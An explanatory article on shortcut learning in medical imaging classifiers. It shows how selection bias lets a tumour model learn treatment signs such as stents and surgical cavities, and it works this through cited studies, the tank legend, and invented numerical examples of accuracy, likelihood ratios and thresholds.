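# Shortcut learning from selection bias in medical imaging: when a tumour classifier learns signs of treatment

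## Image classifiers, test sets and shortcuts

A medical image classifier is a computer model that takes an image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan, and returns a score for how likely a condition is. Developers train it on thousands of images with known diagnoses, and it learns whatever features of those images correlate with the diagnosis. These usually include signs of the disease, but they can also include the look of a particular scanner, a ruler beside a skin lesion, or a drain that a doctor put in because the patient was already ill. A classifier that relies on such features may do well in testing and then fail on patients whose images lack them. Researchers call this shortcut learning. One common source is selection bias, a systematic difference between the patients whose images enter a dataset and the patients the model is meant for.

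Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that finds tumours on scans of people who do not yet have a diagnosis. Its developers search the archive for scans with a confirmed tumour. Most of these were taken after treatment began, so many show a treatment sign, meaning anything visible in an image because of the patient's treatment, such as a stent, drain, clip or surgical cavity. The tumour-free scans come mostly from people who never had treatment. When the developers label the scans "tumour" and "no tumour", the labels largely separate treated from untreated patients, and the model learns that difference. Treated patients then get high scores. Some patients with an untreated tumour, whom the hospital wanted to find, get low scores because their scans contain only lesion signs, the features visible because of the disease itself.

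This case is a constructed illustration. It describes no real hospital, dataset or product.

### The tank story

Teachers of machine learning have long used a different example. In the best-known version, the US Army trained a neural network (the type of model behind most image classifiers) to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, then failed on new ones. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy weather.

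The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on almost every point. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the time of the Gulf War, and the tanks are in sunshine in some and under cloud in others. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cause was two rolls of film developed differently. A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks*, calls the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it in nearly the same words but doesn't say that it is a legend.

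The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen found no sign that anyone confirmed this, and supposes that people turned the question into a finding as they retold it. Retelling also distorted the story of a classifier of dogs and wolves, and did so much faster. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained it badly, so that it relied on the snow in the background, to see whether people could catch the fault. By 2017 a writer was presenting it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

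One real case comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes. He had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box and therefore one class at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The resulting classifier performed surprisingly well, but Dietterich's team then looked at an attribution map, a picture showing which parts of an image most affected the model's score, and found that the classifier relied on the bubbles instead of the insects.

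A constructed case can make a mechanism clear, but it is not evidence of how often the failure happens or how large it is. Branwen is sceptical that biased datasets regularly ruin working systems, because people would then have real examples to tell. Medical imaging does have real examples, the best known being chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The tank legend also misleads about how much a model that uses a shortcut fails to learn, since its network learned nothing except the weather. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied a model that outlines organs in pregnancy ultrasound images, which usually carry text and measurement marks. When they erased the marks, the model's overlap with the correct outline of the fetal head fell from 77% to 71%, so it had relied partly on the marks but had also learned a good deal of anatomy.

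### Training and testing

Most image classifiers are deep neural networks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the usual design in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The image passes through many layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the previous one. Near the end, the network produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the image. In one common network, the list has 1,024 entries. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. During training, a program measures how far each image's score is from its label (1 for disease, 0 for none) and adjusts all the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times.

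The label does not mark where the disease is or what it looks like, so a model can reduce its error by using any feature that separates the two classes of images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) lists the fact that the training task does not forbid unintended cues among the main reasons why models pick them up.

A large network can also memorise its training images, so developers test it on images it was not trained on. They usually divide a collection at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a held-out set used only for testing. Glocker and colleagues divided 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, into 76,205 for training, 12,673 for validation and 38,240 for testing. They kept all of each patient's images in a single set, since a model could otherwise score better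 by recognising patients from its training images.

A random split makes the held-out set resemble the training set, biases included. If treated patients dominate the tumour images in the collection, they also dominate those in the held-out set. An external test set, with images from a different hospital, period or collection, may not share this bias if its source selected patients differently. Such tests are still uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies of foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of the studies, or 24.5%.

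### What the usual measures mean

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and the classifier flags every image that scores above it. The counts below are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free patients whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease, 10% in this table. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. Here, only 80 of the 260 flagged patients, about 31%, have the disease. If half of the patients had it, 80% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

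The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in diseased than in disease-free patients. For a flag in the table, it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. The same ratio for a drain or a clip in a set of training images measures how strong a cue the object is.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two disease-free patients score 0.5 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The CheXpert classifier of Glocker and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.87 for fluid around the lungs.

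Each of these figures depends on who is in the test set. A sensitivity of 80% could mean that the classifier finds 80% of tumours in treated and untreated patients alike, or that it finds nearly all of them in treated patients and few in the rest. To tell which is true, researchers need separate figures for subgroups, which are parts of the test set whose members share some feature, such as tumour patients without a treatment sign.

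### Spurious correlations, confounders and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not where the model will be used. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that the model relies on. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations in the data from the model's reliance on them, and they identify two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model meant to classify the bird can learn the background instead. Others come from the way people gathered the data, and the researchers attribute these to selection bias.

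The tumour example involves both. Even outside the archive, people with certain stents or surgical cavities are more likely than others to have had a tumour, and selection makes this association much stronger in the dataset than it would be in a clinic. The association is useless for first diagnosis, because patients awaiting one have not been treated for the disease. The same cavity might be relevant to a model used to monitor patients after surgery, so whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task.

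A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the label, such as the hospital, that can produce a spurious correlation. If a cancer centre supplies most of the tumour scans and a general hospital most of the others, the look of each hospital's scans correlates with a label, although neither scanner causes tumours. A treatment sign such as a stent is a consequence of the disease, because the tumour leads to treatment and the treatment leaves the stent. Steinmann and colleagues warn that dealing with confounders does not necessarily remove shortcuts that arise along such a causal chain. They also note that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself.

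The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The paper brought together failures that researchers had discussed under names such as dataset bias, the tank legend and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading its questioners' faces. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple network was trained on pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures of this kind very well, but did no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels had all fitted the training images equally well, and the network had learned to use position. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model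 learns accidents of its training images and already does badly on held-out ones, because a shortcut also works on held-out images.

### Correlation, read-out and reliance

To show that the tumour classifier's score depends on stents, an auditor needs a test that varies the stent while keeping the tumour the same. It isn't enough to find that stents are correlated with the tumour label in the dataset, or that the presence of a stent can be predicted from the model's features.

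Researchers began to argue about this distinction after Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Many feared that disease classifiers were using it. The usual check is a read-out test, which freezes a trained network, replaces its last layer and trains only the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues ran this test on several networks. For telling Black patients from the rest, the features of a disease classifier gave an AUC of 0.78, as did those of a network trained only on everyday photographs. An untrained network with random weights still gave 0.67. Neither of these last two networks had been trained on X-rays before the test, so neither could have learned to use race in reading them. Glocker and colleagues therefore treat successful read-out as necessary,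 but not sufficient, for concluding that a classifier relies on race.

The features of foundation models can also reveal the site or scanner an image came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, predicted the scanning site from the features of a pretrained brain-MRI model with a score of 0.948, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An untrained copy scored 0.956, and the raw scan, shrunk to 12 points a side, scored 0.95. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a simple read-out identified the scanner almost perfectly from the features of each of the 11 blood-cell models tested. Because every model scored near the maximum, the score did not help explain which models performed best on other datasets.

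Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how well patient attributes could be read out of a model's features and how much the final classifier relied on them, using 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. They removed the information linearly related to each attribute from the features, retrained the final classifier and recorded the fall in its AUC. Sex was easy to read out (AUC 0.942), yet removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read out (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, the largest fall among the 24 attributes. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these falls. That association is therefore a more useful warning of reliance than read-out is, at least for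 this hospital and for models that have not been retrained end to end. The method also misses information that a more flexible classifier could still use.

An attribute that correlates with a disease and can be predicted from a model's features is not always a shortcut. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a skin-disease model, raising or lowering the amount of age information in its features. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, age could be predicted from the features to within about ten years, and the model missed more acne in older people. But this difference in performance did not change systematically with the amount of age information. In a set of chest X-rays where the researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between age and disease, the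 difference in performance did change systematically. The researchers tested only for unequal performance across ages, so the acne model may still use age in ways that help it.

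## How treated patients come to dominate a training set

Treatment signs become linked to the tumour label when developers assemble their images. Ordinary decisions about which patients to search for, which of their scans to use and whom to compare them with are enough to create this link, even if nobody prefers treated patients.

### Assembling the images

Developers usually start with patients confirmed to have had the disease. Researchers at National Taiwan University Hospital described this step clearly in *Detection of pancreatic cancer with two- and three-dimensional radiomic analysis* (2023). They searched the hospital's cancer registry for patients whose pancreatic cancer had been confirmed by a tissue or cell sample, then took their CT scans from the image archive, which gave them 546 patients. For a nationwide test set, they found scans for 671 people who held a severe-illness certificate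 for pancreatic cancer from Taiwan's public health insurance.

A search like this finds people only after diagnosis, when many have already started treatment. Requiring firmer proof of the diagnosis can make the imbalance worse, because the best specimen for a pathologist is the surgically removed tumour. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Image Analysis* reports that the pancreas scans in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a widely used public collection, come from 420 patients who had tumours or cysts removed at one New York cancer hospital. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2025) lists these patients as candidates for surgery, which suggests that they were scanned before the operation. Some scans would still show a stent, since doctors often drain a blocked bile duct before surgery.

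The developers then choose a scan for each patient. Someone with a tumour may have one or two scans before treatment and many more once it starts, to check whether chemotherapy is working or whether the tumour has come back. Developers who take whichever scan is available will therefore mostly get ones made after treatment began. The earliest scan may be missing from the archive if the patient had it at a local hospital before moving to the cancer centre.

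*Delta Radiomic Features Predict Resection Margin Status and Overall Survival* shows how much the timing matters. The patients had pancreatic cancer and received other treatment before their surgery. In one group, the number with a biliary stent rose from 4 before that treatment to 19 after it. In the other group, it rose from 6 to 9.

A strict rule about scan dates helps keep treated patients out of a training set. For their own hospital's patients, the Taiwanese researchers used only the last scan before the diagnosis. For the nationwide set, they used the scan closest to the date of the certificate, which can let in scans from the first weeks of treatment.

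Some developers also remove images that are hard to read. *Improved Pancreatic Cancer Detection and Localization on CT Scans*, a study from Eindhoven, excluded patients whose scans had artefacts, such as those from metal stents. This removes a strong cue, but it also removes patients whose tumours had blocked the bile duct, and clinics will still see such patients.

Tumour-free images usually come from a different source than the tumour images, because developers need independent evidence that the people scanned are healthy. The Taiwanese nationwide set contains 73 kidney and liver donors, whom doctors had scanned before the donation, and 733 patients of the university hospital with a normal pancreas. The Eindhoven researchers took their comparison scans from a trial in people with oesophageal cancer. The test set in *Fully Automatic Deep Learning Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma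 Detection* combined 281 patients from the New York hospital and 80 people with a normal pancreas from a US government research hospital. All the tumours came from the first hospital and all the normal scans from the second, so differences in how the two hospitals' scans look also correlate with the label.

Organ donors are about the least likely people in a hospital to have a stent, a chemotherapy port or a surgical cavity. Patients who came in with symptoms but turned out not to have cancer would be a better comparison group. PANORAMA, a public competition for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT, comes closer to this. According to its *Data Splits* page, a patient counts as negative only if the most common form of pancreatic cancer does not appear within 36 months of the initial scan. However, PANORAMA also includes cases from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, so it shares some of that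 collection's selection bias.

Danaei and colleagues reviewed 46 public abdominal CT datasets, with 50,256 scans in total, and found that 59.1% of the cases were reused from other datasets. One collection of liver tumours, with scans from before and after therapy, is included whole in the Decathlon and supplies 94% of the cases in another dataset. A doctor rated the 19 datasets that had at least 100 cases and judged 57% to be at high risk of selection bias. The reviewers define selection bias loosely, as limited variety among the cases, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how many datasets contain too many treated patients.

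A developer who downloads a merged dataset may not know which patients were treated. Later users sometimes find out, but the images are distributed without their findings. *In the Picture* (2025) proposes a continuously updated review of medical imaging datasets, because an ordinary review cannot include biases and shortcuts that researchers discover after it is published.

### What treatment leaves in a scan

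A biliary stent is a plastic or metal tube that holds the bile duct open when a tumour squeezes it shut. It appears as a bright line or ring near the pancreas, and a metal one can cause streaks in the image of the surrounding tissue. Surgeons leave small metal clips that close blood vessels, and a cavity where the tumour was. The cavity may contain fluid, air or blood, and its appearance changes as the patient heals.

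Other signs can be far from the tumour. Patients who need repeated chemotherapy often have an infusion port, a small reservoir under the skin of the chest with a tube running into a large vein. A chest scan will show it whether the cancer is in the lung or the bowel. Radiation changes are harder to recognise than any of these objects because they have no definite shape. They include scarring in the lung and damaged blood vessels in the brain that leak the contrast agent doctors inject to make abnormal tissue stand out.

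Some treatment begins before the diagnosis is certain. A patient who arrives with jaundice may get a stent before the biopsy result, so a training set limited to scans from before the diagnosis will still include some that show stents.

### The causal diagram

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality Matters in Medical Imaging*, recommend that developers draw a diagram of how their data came about, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a classifier that predicts a disease, the arrow runs from the disease to the image, because the disease changes how the image looks. Castro et al. call this task anticausal because the model has to infer the cause from its effect. For a model that outlines an organ, the arrow runs from the image to the outline, because a person draws the correct outline by looking at the image.

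In the tumour example, the disease affects the image in two ways. The tumour displaces or alters tissue, which produces lesion signs, and it leads to treatment, which produces treatment signs. Both effects usually apply to patients in the archive, but only the first applies to someone waiting for a first diagnosis, apart from the occasional early stent.

The diagram also needs a node for selection, which represents whether an image gets into the dataset. Castro, Walker and Glocker show that the effect of selection depends on which variables have arrows into this node. If selection depends only on whether the patient has the disease, the dataset has the wrong proportion of tumours, but its tumour images still look like those of tumour patients in general. If selection depends on both the disease and something visible in the image, it can create an association between the two that is absent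 from the population, or strengthen an existing one.

Selection by confirmed diagnosis is of the second kind, although it looks like the first. Treated patients have more scans and better proof of disease, so among people with tumours the treated ones are more likely to get in. The size of the effect follows from a simple rule about odds, which here means the number of treated patients for each untreated one:

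odds in the dataset = odds among all tumour patients × (chance that a treated patient's image gets in ÷ chance that an untreated patient's image gets in)

If treated and untreated patients were equally common, but a treated patient's image were four times as likely to enter the training set, treated patients would make up 80% of the tumour images.

The comparison group also strengthens the link between stents and tumours. Doctors place biliary stents for gallstones and inflammation of the pancreas too, so some patients in an ordinary hospital have a stent but no tumour. Developers who use donors as controls leave these patients out of the dataset. Halving the share of tumour-free people who have a stent doubles the stent's likelihood ratio, even if the tumour images stay the same.

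### Spectrum bias in older diagnostic tests

Epidemiologists knew much of this before anyone trained a network on scans. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued that a test can look excellent because of the range of patients in the study, a problem now called spectrum bias. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, which seemed to identify colon cancer very well when most of the patients studied had advanced disease. The test did much worse when researchers tried it on people with earlier cancers or other illnesses.

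Two later reviews estimated its size using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of tests. Studies that took diseased patients from one group and controls from another reported diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of a single clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, this would raise the reported odds ratio from 16 to 48, which corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 87% each.

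Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) covered 487 studies in *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. The diagnostic odds ratio was inflated most, by a factor of 4.9, in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this estimate is compatible with no inflation or with a great deal. The evidence was firmer for a smaller effect from using existing data, as anyone who searches an archive does. This raised the odds ratio by a factor of 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2).

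These figures come mainly from conventional tests and shouldn't be applied directly to image classifiers, but spectrum effects are easy to find in classifiers too. In the Taiwanese nationwide test, sensitivity was 71% for tumours under 2 cm, 93% for those of 2 to 4 cm and 98.5% for larger ones, so the overall figure of 92% would have been lower in a group with more small tumours. Small tumours are harder to see, which can explain this difference without shortcut learning.

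A poor choice of patients distorts only the estimate of a blood test's accuracy, because the test's chemistry is the same whoever is in the study. An image classifier learns from its patients, so a poor choice in its training set also changes which features it uses. A later study with well-chosen patients will measure the classifier's accuracy correctly but won't change those features.

### Biliary stents in pancreatic cancer scans

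In January 2022, *Radiology: Imaging Cancer* published an exchange about whether stents can distort this kind of research. It concerned *Radiomic Features at CT Can Distinguish Pancreatic Cancer from Noncancerous Pancreas* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the Taiwanese group with 436 cancer patients and 479 healthy controls. Radiomics turns a region of a scan into hundreds of measurements of density, shape and texture. Suman, Patra and colleagues (2022) raised the impact of biliary stents in *Radiomics for Detection of Pancreas Adenocarcinoma on CT Scans*, and members of the Taiwanese group replied. Other papers provide evidence on both sides.

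Stents are common enough in such data to make the concern reasonable. *A Dual-Task Synergy-Driven Generalization Framework for Pancreatic Cancer Segmentation in CT Scans* (2025) reports that 74 of the 281 Decathlon patients with public labels had a stent. Another 101 had other kinds of pancreatic growth, which leaves 106 with the common form of cancer and no stent. If all the stented patients also had the common form, as is likely, 41% of the patients with that cancer had a stent. Few healthy controls would have one. The paper's own model, which outlines tumours, did markedly worse on this collection than on two others. The paper attributes this to both the stents and the mixture of diseases, so the stents' contribution is unknown.

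Suman's group had already examined the public collections in *Quality gaps in public pancreas imaging datasets* (2021), aiming to measure their faults and supply labels missing from the original releases. PANORAMA uses those labels to distinguish the common cancer from other growths in the Decathlon scans.

The Taiwanese method offers some protection because it measures only the pancreas and the tumour. An infusion port or a clip elsewhere in the body cannot affect the score. In the group's 2023 study, one of the most useful measurements was the median brightness of a small patch, and patches with cancer were darker than those without. A stent is bright, so this result suggests that the measurement reflected the tumour rather than a stent.

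That protection is incomplete. The bile duct passes through the head of the pancreas, so a stent often lies inside the region that the method measures, and streaks from metal can reach further. The most useful measurement in the 2023 study was of how coarse and uneven the texture was. Pancreatic cancer makes tissue uneven, but a stent could have the same effect.

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on stents would be to report its sensitivity separately for cancer patients with and without stents, or to cover parts of the scan and see whether the score changes, as other researchers have done by masking the pancreas. Until someone does this for a given classifier, stents are a plausible source of inflated accuracy, but we don't know how much they contribute.

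### Brain tumours before and after surgery

Brain tumour researchers treat scans from before and after surgery as separate tasks. The Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), a competition in which models outline tumours on MRI scans, concentrated for more than a decade on scans from before surgery. In 2024 the organisers extended it to scans from after surgery and added the surgical cavity to the structures that models must outline.

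Bouget, Faanes and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic and Standardized Surgical Reporting for Central Nervous System Tumors*, explain why tumours are harder to outline on scans taken after surgery. Surgery shifts the anatomy and leaves a cavity and traces of blood, while any remaining tumour is often small and fragmented. The best 2024 entries reached an overlap with the correct outline of 76% for tumour tissue that takes up contrast agent and 71% for the cavity, well below the usual results for scans taken before surgery. Bouget and colleagues trained a separate model for each structure, and reached 87% for the main tumour before surgery and 70% for the remainder afterwards. Part of this gap is due to size. The average volume was about 30 ml before surgery and 5 ml after it, and a small error in the outline reduces the overlap more when the tumour is small.

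The same data show a problem with labelling scans by diagnosis. Before surgery, 7,106 of 7,171 examinations showed a tumour large enough to count. After surgery, only 1,674 of 2,648 did, or 63%. If a developer had labelled all the later scans "tumour" because every patient had a confirmed brain tumour, more than a third of those scans would have shown little or no tumour. They would still have shown the surgical cavity, which a classifier could learn to associate with the label.

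Months after radiotherapy, new bright areas may appear on a patient's follow-up scans. These can be either a recurrence of the tumour or radiation damage, which both take up contrast agent and look alike on MRI. In *Multimodal classification of Radiation-Induced Contrast Enhancements and tumor recurrence using deep learning*, Peretzke, Hanstein and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in 92 patients at Heidelberg, using biopsy results as the correct answer. They trained a network on different combinations of the scan taken after surgery, the follow-up scan with the new bright area and a map of the radiation dose. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of predictions that were right and has a maximum of 1. They averaged this score over the two diagnoses.

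The network scored 0.58 in validation when given only the follow-up scan and 0.78 when given only the dose map, even though the map doesn't show the new bright area. It scored 0.83 with both. A version with all three inputs later scored 0.92 on separate test patients, but there were only 12 of them, so that score corresponds to one mistake.

Using the dose map is legitimate here because every patient had received radiation, the question was what had happened since, and the doctors who must answer it also know the dose. In a dataset for first diagnosis, nearly all irradiated patients would be labelled "tumour", so the classifier could learn to treat radiation damage as a sign of cancer, even in patients whose tumour had not returned.

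## The tumour-scan example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show where the tumour classifier fails when it moves from its training set to a clinic. Suppose the developers collect 2,000 scans, half of them from patients with a tumour. A treatment sign appears in 90% of the tumour scans and 2% of the others. A lesion sign appears in 85% of the tumour scans, because some tumours are too small or faint to see, and in 10% of the others, because cysts and scars can look like tumours. Within each class the two signs are independent, so a treated tumour is as likely to be visible as an untreated one.

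Multiplying these percentages gives the number of scans of each kind. For example, 900 tumour scans show a treatment sign, and 15% of those, or 135, show no lesion sign. The last column is the share of scans in each row that have a tumour.

| Treatment sign | Lesion sign | Tumour scans | Tumour-free scans | Probability of tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 765 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Yes | No | 135 | 18 | 88.2% |
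| No | Yes | 85 | 98 | 46.4% |
| No | No | 15 | 882 | 1.7% |

A rule that flags every scan with a treatment sign gets 900 tumour scans and 980 tumour-free scans right, so its accuracy (the share of all scans it classifies correctly) is 94%. A rule that flags every scan with a lesion sign is less accurate on these scans, at 87.5%, because it gets 850 tumour scans and 900 tumour-free scans right.

Real data come close to the example's high figures for treatment. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a chest drain in 80% of the test X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a large public collection. In the example, 900 of the 920 scans with a treatment sign, or 98%, have a tumour. *Deep learning-based biliary stent classification and transfer learning adaptation*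 describes 151 consecutive patients who received biliary stents at a Korean hospital, all but two of whom had cancer. Doctors placed these stents through the skin, so the proportion with cancer may be lower among patients who get theirs through an endoscope.

### Combining the two signs

A good classifier would use both signs, and likelihood ratios show how much weight each deserves. Every test result has its own ratio, as Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, explain, so the absence of a sign is evidence too. The four ratios are:

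- treatment sign present: 90% ÷ 2% = 45
- treatment sign absent: 10% ÷ 98% = 0.102
- lesion sign present: 85% ÷ 10% = 8.5
- lesion sign absent: 15% ÷ 90% = 0.167

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. When the signs are independent within each class, it becomes:

odds of a tumour = odds before looking × ratio for the treatment sign × ratio for the lesion sign

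Half of the scans have a tumour, so the odds of a tumour before looking at a scan are 1. For an untreated patient with a visible lesion, the odds are 0.102 × 8.5 = 0.867, which is a probability of 0.867 / 1.867 = 46%. For a treated patient without a visible lesion, the odds are 45 × 0.167 = 7.5, which is a probability of 88%. Both probabilities match the table.

The last layer of a neural network can do this calculation, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses such a sum to combine predictions from reliable and unreliable features. In the example, the log odds are −4.07 for a scan with neither sign. A treatment sign adds 6.09 and a lesion sign adds 3.93. A total above zero means a probability above 50%, which a treatment sign alone is enough to reach, while a lesion sign alone falls just short.

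At a 50% threshold, a classifier that makes the best possible use of both signs therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses the treatment sign alone. It flags every treated patient and no untreated one. Its accuracy is 94%, and would be about the same on a held-out test set with the same mix of scans.

If the classifier also flagged untreated patients with a visible lesion, it would catch 85 more tumours but raise 98 more false alarms, making only 13 more mistakes in 2,000 scans. If it stopped flagging treated patients without a visible lesion, it would avoid 18 false alarms but miss 135 more tumours, making 117 more mistakes.

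*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a well-known constructed example in machine learning with the same structure. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the digits are deliberately mislabelled, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. When shape and colour disagree, the odds favour colour by 4 to 3 in the first part and 3 to 1 in the second, so always following colour gives the highest accuracy on the training data. In the test data, colour matched the label only 10% of the time, and a network trained in the standard way did worse than guessing.

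### Patients awaiting a first diagnosis

The hospital then uses the classifier for its intended purpose, on 1,000 untreated patients. Of these, 100 have a tumour and none has a treatment sign. As before, lesion signs appear in 85% of patients with a tumour and 10% of the rest. The highest score any patient can get is 46%, so at a 50% threshold the classifier flags nobody. It misses all 100 tumours but is still 90% accurate, because it correctly classifies the 900 patients without a tumour.

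Flagging every patient with a lesion sign would find 85 tumours and cause 90 false alarms. That rule is 89.5% accurate, slightly less than a classifier that finds nothing. Accuracy weights a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, which no clinic would do. The ranking also depends on prevalence, and the lesion rule would be more accurate if more than about 10.5% of the patients had tumours.

The classifier's scores are nearly correct in this clinic only because two errors happen to almost cancel. Of the patients with a lesion sign, 85 of 175 (49%) have a tumour, and the classifier gives each of them a 46% chance. It multiplies their odds by 0.102 because they have no treatment sign, but its absence is uninformative here because nobody has been treated. It also fails to multiply the odds by 0.111 to account for tumours being rarer here than in the training set. In a clinic where 30% of untreated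 patients had tumours, 78% of patients with a lesion sign would have a tumour, but the classifier would still score them at 46% and flag nobody.

So in the clinic with 10% prevalence, even a classifier with perfectly correct probabilities would flag nobody at a 50% threshold. That threshold is unsuitable there, but it is a common default. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) examined 53 papers that used public medical image collections. Roughly three quarters reported no rule for turning scores into decisions. Godau and colleagues assume that most of these picked the class with the highest score, which means a 50% threshold when there are two classes. In their experiments on 30 image classification tasks, a threshold tuned on development data was no longer the best one when prevalence changed.

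Their remedy is to adjust the scores to the prevalence expected in the clinic, using the likelihood ratio logic above. This works only if diseased patients look the same in the clinic as in the training set, even if they are more or less common. In the tumour example they don't, because 90% of the tumour scans in training had a treatment sign and none in the clinic does. Adjusting from 50% prevalence to 10% would reduce the score of an untreated patient with a visible lesion from 46% to 9%, although the correct probability is 49%. The classifier has already lowered the odds because the treatment sign is missing, and the adjustment would lower them again.

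### Patients after treatment

Suppose the hospital also tries the classifier on 1,000 patients who have finished treatment, to see whether their tumours have returned. All 1,000 patients have a treatment sign, and 300 have a recurrence. Every score is at least 88%, so the classifier flags everyone. It finds all 300 recurrences but also raises 700 false alarms, so its accuracy is 30%.

| Patients | Rule | Tumours found | False alarms | Accuracy |
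|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 untreated, 100 with a tumour | Classifier at 50% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 untreated, 100 with a tumour | Lesion sign | 85 | 90 | 89.5% |
| 1,000 treated, 300 with a recurrence | Classifier at 50% | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 1,000 treated, 300 with a recurrence | Lesion sign | 255 | 70 | 88.5% |

A treated patient without a visible lesion gets a score of 88%, but only 45 of the 675 such patients, or 7%, have a recurrence. All treated patients have the treatment sign, so it can't help identify which of them have a recurrence. The classifier still multiplies each treated patient's odds by 45.

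### When a new threshold is enough

Two classifiers can make the same decisions at a 50% threshold even if one has learned much more about tumours than the other. The classifier described above combines both signs. Another might have learned only the treatment sign, and would give a probability of 98% to every patient who has it and 9% to everyone else. Both are 94% accurate on the training collection.

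Their AUCs are 0.98 and 0.94 on that collection, so both look excellent. Among untreated patients, the combined classifier still gives higher scores to those with a lesion sign than to those without one, and its AUC is 0.875. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20%, for example, would make it find 85 of the 100 tumours, as the lesion rule does. The treatment-only classifier gives all untreated patients the same score, so its AUC among them is 0.5 and any threshold flags all of them or none. Adjusting the scores cannot recover information that the classifier never extracted from the scan.

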